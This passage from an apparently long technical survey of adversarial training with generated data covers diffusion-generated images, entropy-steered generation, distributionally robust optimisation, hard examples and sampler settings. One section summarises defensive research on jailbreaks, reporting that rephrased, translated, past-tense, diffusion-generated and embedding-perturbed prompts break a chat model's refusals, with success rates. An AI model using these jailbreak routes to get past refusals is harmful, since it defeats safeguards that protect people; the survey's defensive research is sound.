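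Alignment improves accuracy more on unaltered images and against attacks that differ from the one used in training. On the one-million network, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 91.12% to 92.32%, and robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from 66.70% to 69.19%. This is useful because robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Most of the other alignment targets were worse. Aligning the classifier with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, below the baseline. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to matter, since exposure to it was not enough. On ImageNet, aligning with three widely used image encoders (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP) made training collapse, even with λ reduced to 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, helped on CIFAR-10, but only by a quarter of a point.

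### A counterpart for language models

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chat models. Its method, distributional adversarial training, draws new inputs from a generator, as the image recipe does. The similarly named adversarial distributional training of Dong and colleagues instead learns a distribution of perturbations around each input.

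Hu and colleagues aim to train a model that refuses harmful requests however they are worded. Earlier methods trained on a small fixed set of requests, and the resulting models could still fail to refuse a request that was translated or put in the past tense. Hu and colleagues enlarge the set with a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blanks anywhere in a passage. Unlike an ordinary language model, it can start from a response and propose varied prompts that might lead to it. They kept 16 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours.

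The second ingredient is a perturbation of each prompt. Words can't change by small amounts, but a language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its embedding, and those can. For a prompt x and a harmful response r, the inner search looks for a change δ to the embeddings that maximises

log p(r | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ).

The outer step adjusts the model's weights to lower the same quantity, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests. The theory keeps δ inside a norm ball in embedding space, but in the experiments Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity (10⁷ in the code settings) to avoid having to tune it. Only the step size and the number of attack steps, 20 for one model and 40 for the other, limit the size of δ. The method therefore combines generated prompts with short gradient searches, and its results don't measure robustness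 under any particular perturbation budget.

A theorem in the paper bounds the error from using generated prompts instead of natural ones. If the loss lies between −M and M, and the two distributions of prompts differ by an average total variation distance of τ, the expected losses differ by at most 2Mτ. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof is sound, but nobody has measured τ. Training also keeps only the most effective prompts, so its distribution differs from the one in the theorem.

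The test used 100 behaviours and five attacks, and a behaviour counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. One attack draws its prompts from a diffusion language model. The third column gives the result for the most successful of the other four attacks, and lower numbers are better.

| Model and training | Diffusion-generated prompts | Best other attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 98% | 99% | 100% |
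| Embedding changes only | 88% | 13% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% |
| Both | 32% | 8% | 36% |
| Best earlier method (MixAT) | 77% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, no defence | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding changes only | 92% | 14% | 93% |
| Both | 14% | 5% | 18% |
| Best earlier method (MixAT) | 75% | 5% | 75% |

Neither training method was enough alone on Llama. The model was still vulnerable to diffusion-generated prompts after training with embedding changes, and to random misspellings and scrambled words after training on generated prompts. Similarly, when training on generated images, PGD still has to perturb them.

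However, almost all of its lead over MixAT comes from a single attack, which generates prompts in the same way as the training method. The test behaviours come from a different benchmark, so the model hasn't just memorised particular requests, but unlike its rivals it has trained against this kind of attack. It is no better than MixAT against the other four attacks. The table also omits past-tense and translation attacks, although failures against them are the paper's main motivation. The experiment shows that varied prompts fix one large weakness, but not whether they fix others.

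More variety did help within that attack. In a separate series of runs, its success on Llama fell from 54% to 22% as the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16. The drawback is that the models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a test of such requests, compliance fell from 66% to 46% for Llama, about the same as with embedding changes alone, and from 75% to 46% for Qwen. General knowledge scores barely changed.

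### How these gains compare with those from sampling perturbations

For images, the difference in size is large. The table sets the main CIFAR-10 gains at 8/255 beside the perturbation-sampling results from earlier sections.

| Change to training | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 million generated images | 54.37% to 63.35% | 9.0 | AutoAttack |
| Use 20 million and train six times as long | 63.35% to 67.31% | 4.0 | AutoAttack |
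| Then align features | 67.31% to 67.86% | 0.6 | AutoAttack |
| Learn a Gaussian of perturbations per image | 48.26% to 50.56% | 2.3 | Worst of six attacks |
| The same, against a better-tuned baseline | 54.20% to 55.01% | 0.8 | PGD, 100 attack steps |
| Draw Langevin samples (ATENT) | 56.80% to 57.23% | 0.4 | PGD, 20 attack steps |

The first three rows share one architecture, WRN-28-10, but the others use different networks and mostly weaker attacks, so a one-point difference between rows means little. The difference between nine points and two is too large to be explained by these variations in network and attack. The comparison also favors the added images in one respect, because they bring new data, while the samplers work with the original 50,000 photographs.

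The two approaches could in principle work together, but neither of the sampling experiments in the table used generated images, so nobody knows whether their gains would persist if they did. The gains may shrink, as they did for feature alignment, which added 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 without generated images and between 0.5 and 1.3 with them. Varied perturbations may help partly by making 50,000 photographs harder to memorise, and a few million extra images would already provide that benefit.

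## Does steering a generator towards uncertain or worst-case samples help?

The diffusion models in the previous section generated images without taking the classifier into account. Many of those images are probably redundant, since a classifier that has trained on thousands of ordinary frog images learns little from one more. Several methods instead steer the generator towards images on which the classifier's predictions are uncertain, towards classes that are easy to tell apart, or towards images that raise the loss. Steering greatly reduces the amount of data needed in ordinary training. Only one of the methods below comes with measurements of robust accuracy under norm-bounded attacks, and its gains were small.

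### Adding prediction entropy to the score

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, steered a diffusion model with feedback from a classifier that they had already trained on real images. In the entropy version, each denoising step works as follows:

1. Estimate the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image xₜ, using Tweedie's formula.
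2. Run the classifier on x̂₀ and compute its prediction entropy, h(x̂₀).
3. Take the gradient of that entropy with respect to xₜ and add it to the score:

steered score = score(xₜ, y) + ω∇h(x̂₀).

The first term already includes guidance towards the class y, and ω sets the strength of the new term. Without the estimate in step 1, the sampler would have to finish generating the image at every step to get the classifier's output for it.

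An ideal sampler would draw from a density proportional to p(x | y)·exp(ωh(x)). With 100 classes, the classifier's entropy h ranges from 0 to log 100. At ω = 1, the exponential factor therefore multiplies the probability of an image to which the classifier assigns every class equally by 100, relative to an image it classifies with certainty. As with AdvDiff, there is no norm ball, and only the class guidance keeps the label correct.

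The 2023 tests used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have 1,280 photographs and others only five. Classes with fewer than 20 photographs are called "rare classes". Askari-Hemmat and colleagues added generated images to the classes that were short of photographs, then trained a new classifier on the real and generated images together. They compared entropy with two other signals, the classifier's loss and a "hardness" score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its class.

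| Steering signal | FID | Average accuracy | Accuracy on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.63 | 60.16% | 54.79% |
| Loss | 18.48 | 62.19% | 54.78% |
| Hardness | 10.84 | 57.7% | 56.57% |
| Entropy | 21.36 | 65.7% | 57.7% |

Entropy steering gave the best accuracy despite having the worst FID, while the hardness score gave the best FID and the worst average accuracy. FID measures how closely a set of images resembles real ones overall, which is a poor guide to what a classifier has yet to learn.

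Steering towards high entropy may work better than steering towards high loss because, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues, entropy favours images the classifier is undecided about over images it confidently misclassifies. An image that the classifier confidently assigns to another class is more likely to no longer show class y.

### Deliberate Practice

The 2023 method takes feedback from the classifier once. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, took feedback repeatedly throughout training and used no real training images. Their classifier starts training on images generated without steering. Whenever its accuracy on a real validation set stops improving, the diffusion model generates a new batch, steered by the current classifier's entropy. The new images are added to the old ones and training resumes.

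The steering formula is the one above. (One equation in the paper adds the entropy gradient to the noise prediction, which points the opposite way from the score and would lower the entropy. The printed algorithm has the right sign.)

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Deliberate Practice needed 400,000 images to match the accuracy that unsteered generation reached with 3 million. On the full 1,000 classes, 640,000 steered images gave higher accuracy than 13 million unsteered ones. Longer runs on the full dataset gave the following accuracies. The last three columns show accuracy on test sets of sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

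| Training images | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 64 million generated, unsteered (earlier work) | 54% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 9.4% |
| 9.1 million generated, Deliberate Practice | 55.1% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

Steering reduces the number of training images needed far more than it raises the final accuracy, and training on real photographs is still much better for recognising ordinary photographs. The gains on sketches and renditions resemble those Zhao and colleagues found when they used gradient steps on the pixels to search for high-entropy images. All of these figures are ordinary accuracies, and nobody attacked these classifiers inside a norm ball, so the results don't show whether entropy-steered images improve robustness in the sense used here.

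A smaller experiment separates the effect of steering from that of repeated feedback. The classifier trained on 130,000 unsteered images and then on one further batch of 130,000. Raising ω for that batch improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. Accuracy followed the same pattern when the batch was instead selected by generating up to 2.4 million images and keeping the 130,000 with the highest entropy, but this took about five times as much compute. Although a steered image takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an unsteered one, selection takes more compute overall because it discards most of the images it generates.

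Askari-Hemmat and colleagues think harmful outliers likely cause the decline at high ω, but their own theory suggests that selecting too narrowly can lower accuracy even without outliers. They analyse a linear classifier trained only on the points nearest a decision boundary, with labels that are correct by construction. Its predicted accuracy also rises and then falls as the selection gets stricter.

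The images that a classifier finds hard also change during training. Images that it got wrong when they joined the training set had often been easier for it earlier. For the class "school bus", early steered images had odd colours or were nearly grey, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. A fixed set of hard images would stop matching what the classifier finds hard, which is an argument for generating images during training despite the extra computation.

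### Steering towards separable classes

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, did measure robust accuracy, and they steered in nearly the opposite direction. Their theory assumes two Gaussian classes centred at +μ and −μ. The generated classes have the same spread but are centred at +cμ and −cμ, so a larger c moves them further apart. The number of generated points that guarantees a low robust error is proportional to 1/c.

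In a simulation with few samples, training on generated points alone gave robust accuracies of 46.1% at c = 0.5, 65.6% at c = 1 and 76.0% at c = 1.5. The exaggerated data at c = 1.5 therefore did better than ten points from the true distribution, which gave 68.4%.

This result differs from that of Deliberate Practice, which gains by generating points near the boundary, because the two theories treat labels differently. Ouyang and colleagues generate points first and let a classifier label them, so points near the boundary often get the wrong label. If c = 1 puts each centre one standard deviation from the boundary, even the best possible classifier mislabels 16% of the points. It mislabels 31% at c = 0.5 and 7% at c = 1.5. In the Deliberate Practice theory every label is correct, so boundary points are the informative ones. Ouyang and colleagues also use a different final classifier, which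 averages the labelled points and so gains nothing from precise information about where the boundary lies.

To separate classes in practice, they add a contrastive loss to the sampler. For an image a, a partner image p that should resemble it, and the other images k in the batch, one version of the loss is

ℓ = −log( g(a, p) / Σ g(a, k) ), with g(a, k) = exp(f(a)·f(k)/τ),

where f gives a network's features, τ is a constant and the sum covers every image except a itself. If g is 8 for the partner and 1 for each of two other images, the loss is 0.22. If the other two also come close, with g = 4 each, it rises to 0.69. Each denoising step adds λ∇ℓ to the noise prediction, and because the noise prediction points against the score, this moves the image towards a lower loss.

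This version ignores class labels, so it also pushes apart images of the same class. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the points of each class spread into a ring. A variant meant to correct this concentrates on the most similar images from other classes, but using the true class labels in the loss separated the classes best.

On MNIST, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the training set at 5,000 images and varied the share of generated ones. Steering raised both ordinary and robust accuracy in most mixtures. On CIFAR-10, they trained a WRN-28-10 and attacked it with AutoAttack at 8/255, averaging over three runs. DDPM is the original sampler of Ho and colleagues, and DDIM is a faster sampler.

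| Sampler | Generated images | Unsteered | Steered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | +0.31 |
| DDIM | 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | +0.41 |
| DDIM | 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | +0.14 |
| DDPM | 50,000 | 56.30% | 56.18% | −0.12 |
| DDPM | 200,000 | 58.28% | 58.62% | +0.34 |
| DDPM | 1 million | 59.03% | 59.74% | +0.71 |

Steering raised the score in five of the six settings and lowered it slightly in the other, although the paper's text claims an improvement in all six. Runs varied by up to 0.28 points, so several of the gains could be due to chance, but five gains out of six suggest a small real effect. The network scored 50.42% without generated images. Unsteered images added 6 to 9 points, and steering added at most 0.7 more. Results on a dataset of traffic signs were similar: 46.03% without generated images, 56.01% with unsteered images and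 56.27% with steered ones.

### Raising the entropy of the generator's own output

Entropy can also describe the distribution of everything the generator produces, rather than the prediction for one image or the perturbations around it. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) maximise this entropy without a classifier in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*.

The entropy of p depends on log p(x), which a diffusion model doesn't provide, but we can instead work out how the entropy changes when p gains a little probability at x. Up to a constant, the change per unit of added probability is −log p(x), the "surprise" of x, so adding rare images raises the entropy. The gradient of the surprise is −∇log p(x), the negative of the score, which a diffusion model has already learned. A fine-tuning method that needs only the gradient of its reward can therefore get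 that gradient from the existing network as it is.

One round of fine-tuning turns the old distribution p_old into the distribution p that maximises

E_p[−log p_old(x)] − α·KL(p ‖ p_old).

The second term keeps the new model close to the old one. The solution has a simple form,

p(x) ∝ p_old(x)^(1 − 1/α).

Suppose the old model makes common images 90% of the time and rare ones 10%, and the two kinds fill equal volumes. At α = 2 the exponent is ½, and the shares become 75% and 25%. At α = 1 the exponent is 0 and the shares are equal, which gives the maximum possible entropy over the images the old model could make. Below 1, the new model makes rare images more often than common ones.

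One exact round at α = 1 would therefore be enough. In practice, scores and fine-tuning are approximate, so De Santi and colleagues run several cautious rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. They prove that this converges if the errors shrink fast enough.

Four rounds of the method filled in a thinly sampled region of a toy distribution. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the single prompt "A creative architecture," three rounds produced buildings that looked more complex and less conventional. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, fell from 22.27 to 19.86.

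No classifier was trained on any of these images. The objective has an obvious weakness for that purpose, because surprise is high both for images of unusual frogs and for botched images of ordinary ones. The theory assumes that the old model makes only valid images. De Santi and colleagues suggest low values of α mainly where validity can be checked separately, such as with a formal verifier for circuit designs.

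### An adversary that changes the generator

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution in some set around the original data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, let the adversary choose the weights of a diffusion model. Writing w for the model in training, φ for the generator's weights and f for the loss, the problem is to

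minimise over w the max of { average f(w, x) over samples x from generator φ : J(φ) ≤ b }.

J(φ) is the generator's ordinary score-matching loss on the original data, and b is the adversary's budget. The adversary may make the generator produce difficult samples as long as the generator still models the real data reasonably well.

The inner search uses reinforcement learning because it can't differentiate directly through random sampling. It makes the denoising paths that led to high-loss samples more probable, and subtracts a penalty on J whose weight rises when J exceeds b and falls otherwise. The generator then produces a dataset, w trains on it, and the cycle repeats. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extended the scheme to other generators that have a usable likelihood bound.

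This budget works very differently from a norm ball. A small J limits the divergence KL(P₀ ‖ P) from the real distribution P₀ to the generator's distribution P. That divergence grows when P gives too little probability to real data, but a small share of new kinds of samples barely raises it. If real data consists of two equally common cases, and the generator gives each 45% and something entirely new 10%, the divergence is log(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.105. The opposite divergence, KL(P ‖ P₀), which older methods use, would be infinite. So within a modest divergence budget a tenth of the samples could be anything, whereas a norm ball of radius 8/255 keeps every image within that distance of its original.

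Conversely, an attack that moves every photograph by 8/255 leaves no probability on the originals, so the divergence can be very large even though the change is invisible. A classifier can be robust in one of these senses but not the other.

Wen and Yang trained a forecaster on California electricity records from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on 14 datasets from other years and regions. The average squared error was 0.0450 with plain training, 0.0271 with added samples from an unsteered diffusion model and 0.0163 with their adversarial generator. The informative comparison is between the last two, where steering made the error 40% lower. The two papers give identical averages for the methods they share, so the second is not an independent replication.

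*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) sets the budget on the samples instead. It limits the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed measure of how far one set of samples must move to become another, which is close to the mean squared distance moved under the best pairing. This is nearer to a norm ball, but the samples share the budget. With 100 samples and a budget of 1, every sample can move by 1, or a single sample can move by 10 while the rest stay still. The method needs only samples from the original generator, and it compares the two generators in the specific situation where a decision must be made.

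In rare situations in a simulated stock-ordering problem, the excess cost over a perfectly informed decision fell from 22.63 to 9.01, compared with 15.89 for Wen and Yang's method. On real retail data, the average cost fell only slightly, from 1,230 to 1,203. Wen and Yang's method did much worse than no protection, at 1,712, because it ordered far too much stock.

In a third test, a robot crossed a space among pedestrians whose paths a generator predicted. Over 200 tasks built from 50 scenes, collisions fell from 22 to 11, and the robot reached its goal 195 times instead of 200. Zhang and colleagues also tried an adversary that moved the predicted paths freely within a distance budget. Collisions rose to 34 and arrivals dropped to 142, apparently because the perturbed paths no longer resembled the way people walk. Norm balls also allow perturbations unlike anything in the data, but an image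 classifier under attack will encounter them, whereas a robot doesn't need to plan for paths that people would never walk.

### The case against hard examples

All of this work assumes that training on difficult samples helps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that some of them reduce robustness in adversarial training. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified each one during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

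In a second experiment, networks trained on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest photographs did about equally well in ordinary training, at 77.60% and 78.46% accuracy respectively. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 39.56% with the easy set but only 8.68% with the hard set, which is worse than guessing.

The attack makes hard images harder. In a two-class logistic model, an image's effect on the weight update is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong class. For an image with a margin of 4, that probability is 0.02, and an attack that removes 0.9 of the margin raises it to 0.04. For a harder image with a margin of 1, the same attack raises it from 0.27 to 0.48. The network then has to fit labels that the perturbed images barely support, and Lee and colleagues argue that it does so by memorising the images.

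Their evidence is fairly good. Robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network began to fit the hard training images. The network classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest photographs correctly under attack when they were in its training set, and about 0% when they were left out. Part of that gap follows from how the photographs were chosen, because they are by definition the ones that networks get wrong. Another test avoids this problem by giving the 5,000 hardest photographs random labels. This hardly changed robust accuracy on test images, so the correct labels had been contributing almost nothing to it. Giving the 5,000 easiest photographs random labels clearly reduced robust accuracy.

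As hard images were removed, robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the photographs were gone, then declined. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to soften the labels. They lower a hard image's target for the labelled class below 100%, in proportion to the image's difficulty, and divide the rest among the other classes. The table gives robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD training | Hardest 10% removed | Labels softened by difficulty |
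|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 84.51% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 74.01% |
| 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.03% |

Removing hard images was slightly harmful at the smallest budget. An image can be useful for training at 2/255 but not at 8/255, because the features that identify its class survive only the smaller perturbation. Applying the same amount of softening to every image gave only 51.99% at 8/255, so the gain comes from treating hard images differently.

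### When an uncertain image teaches

Prediction entropy can be high because the classifier's training data lacked similar images. A blue pumpkin is still clearly a pumpkin, so a classifier trained only on orange ones should learn from it. The data savings of Deliberate Practice suggest that many steered images are of this kind. The rise in accuracy on real validation images supports this. The fall in error on the added images is weak evidence, since memorisation would also cause it.

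Entropy can also be high because the label is wrong. The 2023 diffusion model generated the plant when asked for a "sorrel", which is a horse in ImageNet, and wooden aircraft when asked for a "carpenter's plane". Askari-Hemmat and colleagues fixed this by also giving the generator a real photograph of the class, which requires real training images. Steering can add errors too. At high ω, their pictures of an "African chameleon" could stop looking like chameleons, so they had to balance ω against the class guidance.

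The third possibility, which matters only for adversarial training, is that the label is right and the classifier could learn the image in ordinary training, but a perturbation of 8/255 can erase every feature that identifies the class. Entropy steering moves the generator towards images near the decision boundary, and PGD then pushes each image further across it. Together they may well produce the images that Lee and colleagues recommend removing. This is a prediction, since none of these papers reports adversarial training on entropy-steered images.

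Existing practice tends towards the opposite of entropy steering. Wang, Pang and colleagues filter their smaller generated sets to keep the images that an ordinary classifier scores highest. This kind of filter mainly removes mislabelled images. It may keep some that are hard for the robust classifier, because different images are difficult for the two networks. A natural next experiment would be to check labels with the ordinary classifier and steer by the robust classifier's uncertainty.

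Hard images may also do less harm as the training set grows, since the network has fewer chances to memorise each one. Lee and colleagues report one relevant result. Softening the labels of hard images raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points for TRADES without extra photographs, and by 0.55 points for a training method that adds a large set of unlabelled photographs and lets a classifier label them.

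## How do steps, noise scale and perturbation size change the samples and the robustness?

Every method so far requires choosing the number of steps, the noise scale and the maximum perturbation size. There are three kinds of steps. Attack steps are the iterations of PGD, Langevin steps are noisy gradient steps on an energy, and denoising steps are the iterations of diffusion sampling. Researchers have varied many of these settings, but mostly to see how good the images look or how often they fool a fixed classifier. Few of the comparisons below involve training a classifier at each setting and then attacking it to measure its robustness.

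### Attack steps

In PGD, the number of attack steps times the step size limits how far the search can travel. The usual CIFAR-10 settings are a step size of 2 pixel levels (out of 255) and a perturbation budget of 8. A pixel value that starts at a random point in the ball may have to move up to 16 levels to reach the far face. Seven steps cover 14 levels, which is enough for about seven values in eight, and ten steps cover 20, which is always enough. If the loss were linear, PGD would then be at the worst corner of the ball and further steps would change nothing. Real losses curve, so the gradient's signs change along the way and extra steps still find stronger adversarial examples, as when Mądry and colleagues tested their classifier with twenty attack steps instead of seven.

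Those are attack steps at test time. Zhang and colleagues trained baselines with no attack, a one-step attack and a ten-step attack, and tested each network with a 20-step attack of size 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered images: no attack | One step | Ten steps | Under PGD: no attack | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.75% | 87.16% | 82.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 45.80% |
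| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 91.89% | 87.60% | 76.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.61% | 59.56% | 54.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.48% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 70.41% | 51.04% | 49.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 24.04% |

The one-step networks lost between 4 and 19 points of ordinary accuracy and gained no robustness. One-step training collapsed in all four settings here, though these are single runs and it doesn't collapse every time. No other setting in this section affects robustness as much. The table doesn't show whether thirty attack steps would beat ten, but based on the distance argument, any gain would probably be much smaller.

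Diffusion-based PGD also takes attack steps, each containing several denoising steps. Xue and colleagues used up to ten attack steps of 2 levels within a budget of 16, and the success rate was high after a little more than five. By then, apart from any random start, no pixel value can have moved much more than 10 levels. An ordinary ResNet-50 is fragile enough to be fooled without using the full budget. Because that network was undefended, the result doesn't show how many steps training would need.

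### How big is the noise?

Noise that is tiny in each pixel value adds up over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, typically changes a value by two or three levels, but the ℓ2 length of one draw is about 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55. That is too long for the common ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. It is also about a third of the length of the longest perturbation allowed in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, whose corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the centre.

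The variances of independent draws add, so K Langevin steps of pure noise give each pixel value a standard deviation of σ√K. After 20 steps at σ = 0.01, that is 0.045, or 11.4 levels, which is more than the budget of 8. The table shows the same calculation for the noise scales that published methods use. The calculation ignores gradients, projection and the valid pixel range.

| Noise per Langevin step (0–1 scale) | Where it comes from | Length of one draw | Spread per value after 20 steps | Values outside the 8/255 ball |
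|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | ATENT, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.007 | 0.1 levels | none |
| 0.001 | Probabilistic adversarial training | 0.055 | 1.1 levels | none |
| 0.005 | Joint energy-based model | 0.28 | 5.7 levels | 16% |
| 0.01 | Worked example above | 0.55 | 11.4 levels | 48% |
| 0.12 | ATENT with randomised smoothing | 6.7 | 137 levels | 95% |

Grathwohl and colleagues set the joint energy-based model's noise to 0.01 for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.005 on the 0–1 scale. Over twenty steps, this noise produces a spread of 0.022, below the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Without the conversion, the calculated spread would be twice as large and would exceed the budget.

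The size of a perturbation alone is a poor guide to how harmful it is. As calculated in the first section for a linear unit, changes with random signs typically move the output about 55 times less than changes of the same size that follow the gradient's signs. In a ball of fixed size, noise therefore takes up room that gradient steps would use more effectively.

### What projection does to a noisy chain

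If the pure-noise chain at σ = 0.01 is projected onto the ℓ∞ ball only once, after the 20th step, the 48% of values that have left the ball land exactly on a face, half at +8 levels and half at −8. If it is projected after every step, a value on a face has an even chance of moving inward at the next draw. The chain then settles with roughly a fifth of the values on the faces and the rest distributed almost evenly between them. The spread stays at about 5.4 levels however many steps follow. Without projection, doubling the number of steps would widen the spread by 41%.

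When samples are projected back into the ball at every step, the size of the ball determines how widely they spread, and the noise scale hardly matters once the noise is large enough to cross the ball. A gradient changes this pattern by pushing each value towards one particular face of the ball and holding it there.

Noise has a quite different effect in an ℓ2 ball. Suppose the chain has built up a useful perturbation of length 0.5, at the edge of the ball, and then adds a noise draw of length 0.55. In 3,072 dimensions the draw is almost exactly perpendicular to the existing perturbation, so the new length is √(0.5² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.75. Projecting back to length 0.5 shrinks the whole perturbation by a third, including the useful part. After five such steps, only about 13% of the useful part is left, unless the gradient steps rebuild it. At σ = 0.001, each step erases only 0.6% of it. Moving a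 Langevin sampler from an ℓ∞ ball to an ℓ2 ball without changing the noise scale could easily destroy the attack.

Jagatap and colleagues' comparison of clipping schedules doesn't cover such noisy chains, because the noise in their CIFAR-10 runs adds up to only about a tenth of a level over the ten Langevin steps.

### Why these samplers behave like optimisers

The temperature of a Langevin sampler is σ²/(2η), where η is the step size. The joint energy-based model uses η = 1 and σ = 0.01, which gives

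0.01² / (2 × 1) = 0.00005.

The model's own density has a temperature of 1, so the sampler's temperature of 0.00005 is 20,000 times too low. An image whose energy is 0.001 lower than another's is 0.1% more probable at a temperature of 1, but e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times more probable at 0.00005. Rescaling the pixels doesn't change the sampler's temperature, because it changes the effective step size and the noise together.

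If the energy is quadratic around a minimum, a sample at temperature T has, on average, T/2 more energy per dimension than the minimum. With 3,072 dimensions, that is 1,536 units of energy at the correct temperature and 0.08 at the temperature the sampler uses. The sampler therefore stays very close to the minimum and behaves like an optimiser with a little added noise.

Grathwohl and colleagues accept this because noise at the correct ratio would overwhelm the gradient. Keeping σ = 0.01 and shrinking the step size until the temperature is 1 would require η = 0.00005, and almost all the movement over 20 Langevin steps would then come from the noise. They also point to an alternative, a 2019 generative model by Song and Ermon that learns the score at several noise levels, as diffusion models do. It samples with the correct ratio and moves from high noise to low as the steps shrink. Grathwohl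 and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for the quality of its images.

Cold sampling would give adversarial training strong attacks but little of the hoped-for variety. In the linear example from earlier sections, the worst corner of the 8/255 ball raises the loss by 3. A sampler that worked at a temperature of 0.00005 would reach 95% of that rise, but each value would lie on average only 0.4 levels from its worst face, and two samples would differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.13. Dong and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.56 between two PGD runs from random starts on an ordinary network. The comparison is rough because a real loss isn't linear, but the gap is more than tenfold. At these temperatures, most of the variety must come from the chains' starting points, which PGD with random restarts already varies.

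### More noise in training

ATENT comes closest to testing how noise scale affects a trained model's robustness. Jagatap and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with their usual small noise and another with an effective noise of 0.12 per Langevin step, about 190 times as much. They tested both with a ten-step ℓ2 attack.

| ATENT training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Test budget (ℓ2) |
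|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 85.44% | 65.12% | 0.5 |
| Small noise | 85.44% | 47.38% | 1 |
| Noise of 0.12 | 72.10% | 64.53% | 0.435 |

The noisy network lost 13 points of ordinary accuracy and showed no gain in robust accuracy under PGD, even though it faced a slightly weaker attack than the one in the first row. The runs probably differed in step size as well, so the noise may not account for the whole loss. Jagatap and colleagues meant the noisy version for randomised smoothing, which requires noise during training.

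This fits the earlier account of entropy, in which a high temperature brings the samples close to random noise. Nobody has published a sweep of the noise scale with everything else fixed for ATENT or for probabilistic adversarial training. Both papers use an unscaled noise of 0.001 in their main runs. Zhang and colleagues write that this value "ensures sufficient stochastic exploration", but the claim is hard to believe because the leftover noise in their samples is about a third of a pixel level.

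### Langevin steps

More Langevin steps helped rescue training runs of the joint energy-based model that had diverged. Grathwohl and colleagues went from 20 steps to 40 late in training, when restarting from a saved copy worked less well. They report the effect on stability, but not the accuracy or FID for each number of steps.

It does vary the number of Langevin steps at test time. Before classifying an image, the network can run a few steps from it towards lower energy to try to undo an attack. Grathwohl and colleagues tried 0, 1 and 10 steps, and robustness rose with each increase in both norms. Randomness in a defence can by itself make a gradient attack fail, so they let the attacker differentiate through the sampling and average over five runs of it. They also tried two attacks that use no gradients, which were less effective than PGD. Many adversarial images made against the network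 with no Langevin steps also returned to the correct class after one or ten steps.

The test covered only 300 images, so sampling error alone can reach about three points, and attacks with ten Langevin steps took so much computation that nobody tested more. It is still one of the few tests that varied the number of Langevin steps and measured robustness. The steps were used to clean up images before classification, so the test doesn't show how many steps a sampler needs to produce good training examples.

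Probabilistic adversarial training takes 100 Langevin steps per image, which is probably too many. At the rate calculated earlier, the distance penalty leaves only 0.26% of the starting noise after 30 steps, so even a pixel value that started 255 levels from the original is within one level of it. The other 70 steps can only adjust the balance between the penalty and the loss gradient. If that balance settles quickly, a third of the steps would give nearly the same samples, and starting at the original image would save even more steps. Zhang and colleagues did not test using fewer steps or starting at the original image.

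ATENT used 40 Langevin steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, again without a sweep. In its ℓ2 version, the chain stops before it converges, so a fair comparison of step counts would require readjusting the distance penalty for each one.

### Denoising steps inside an attack

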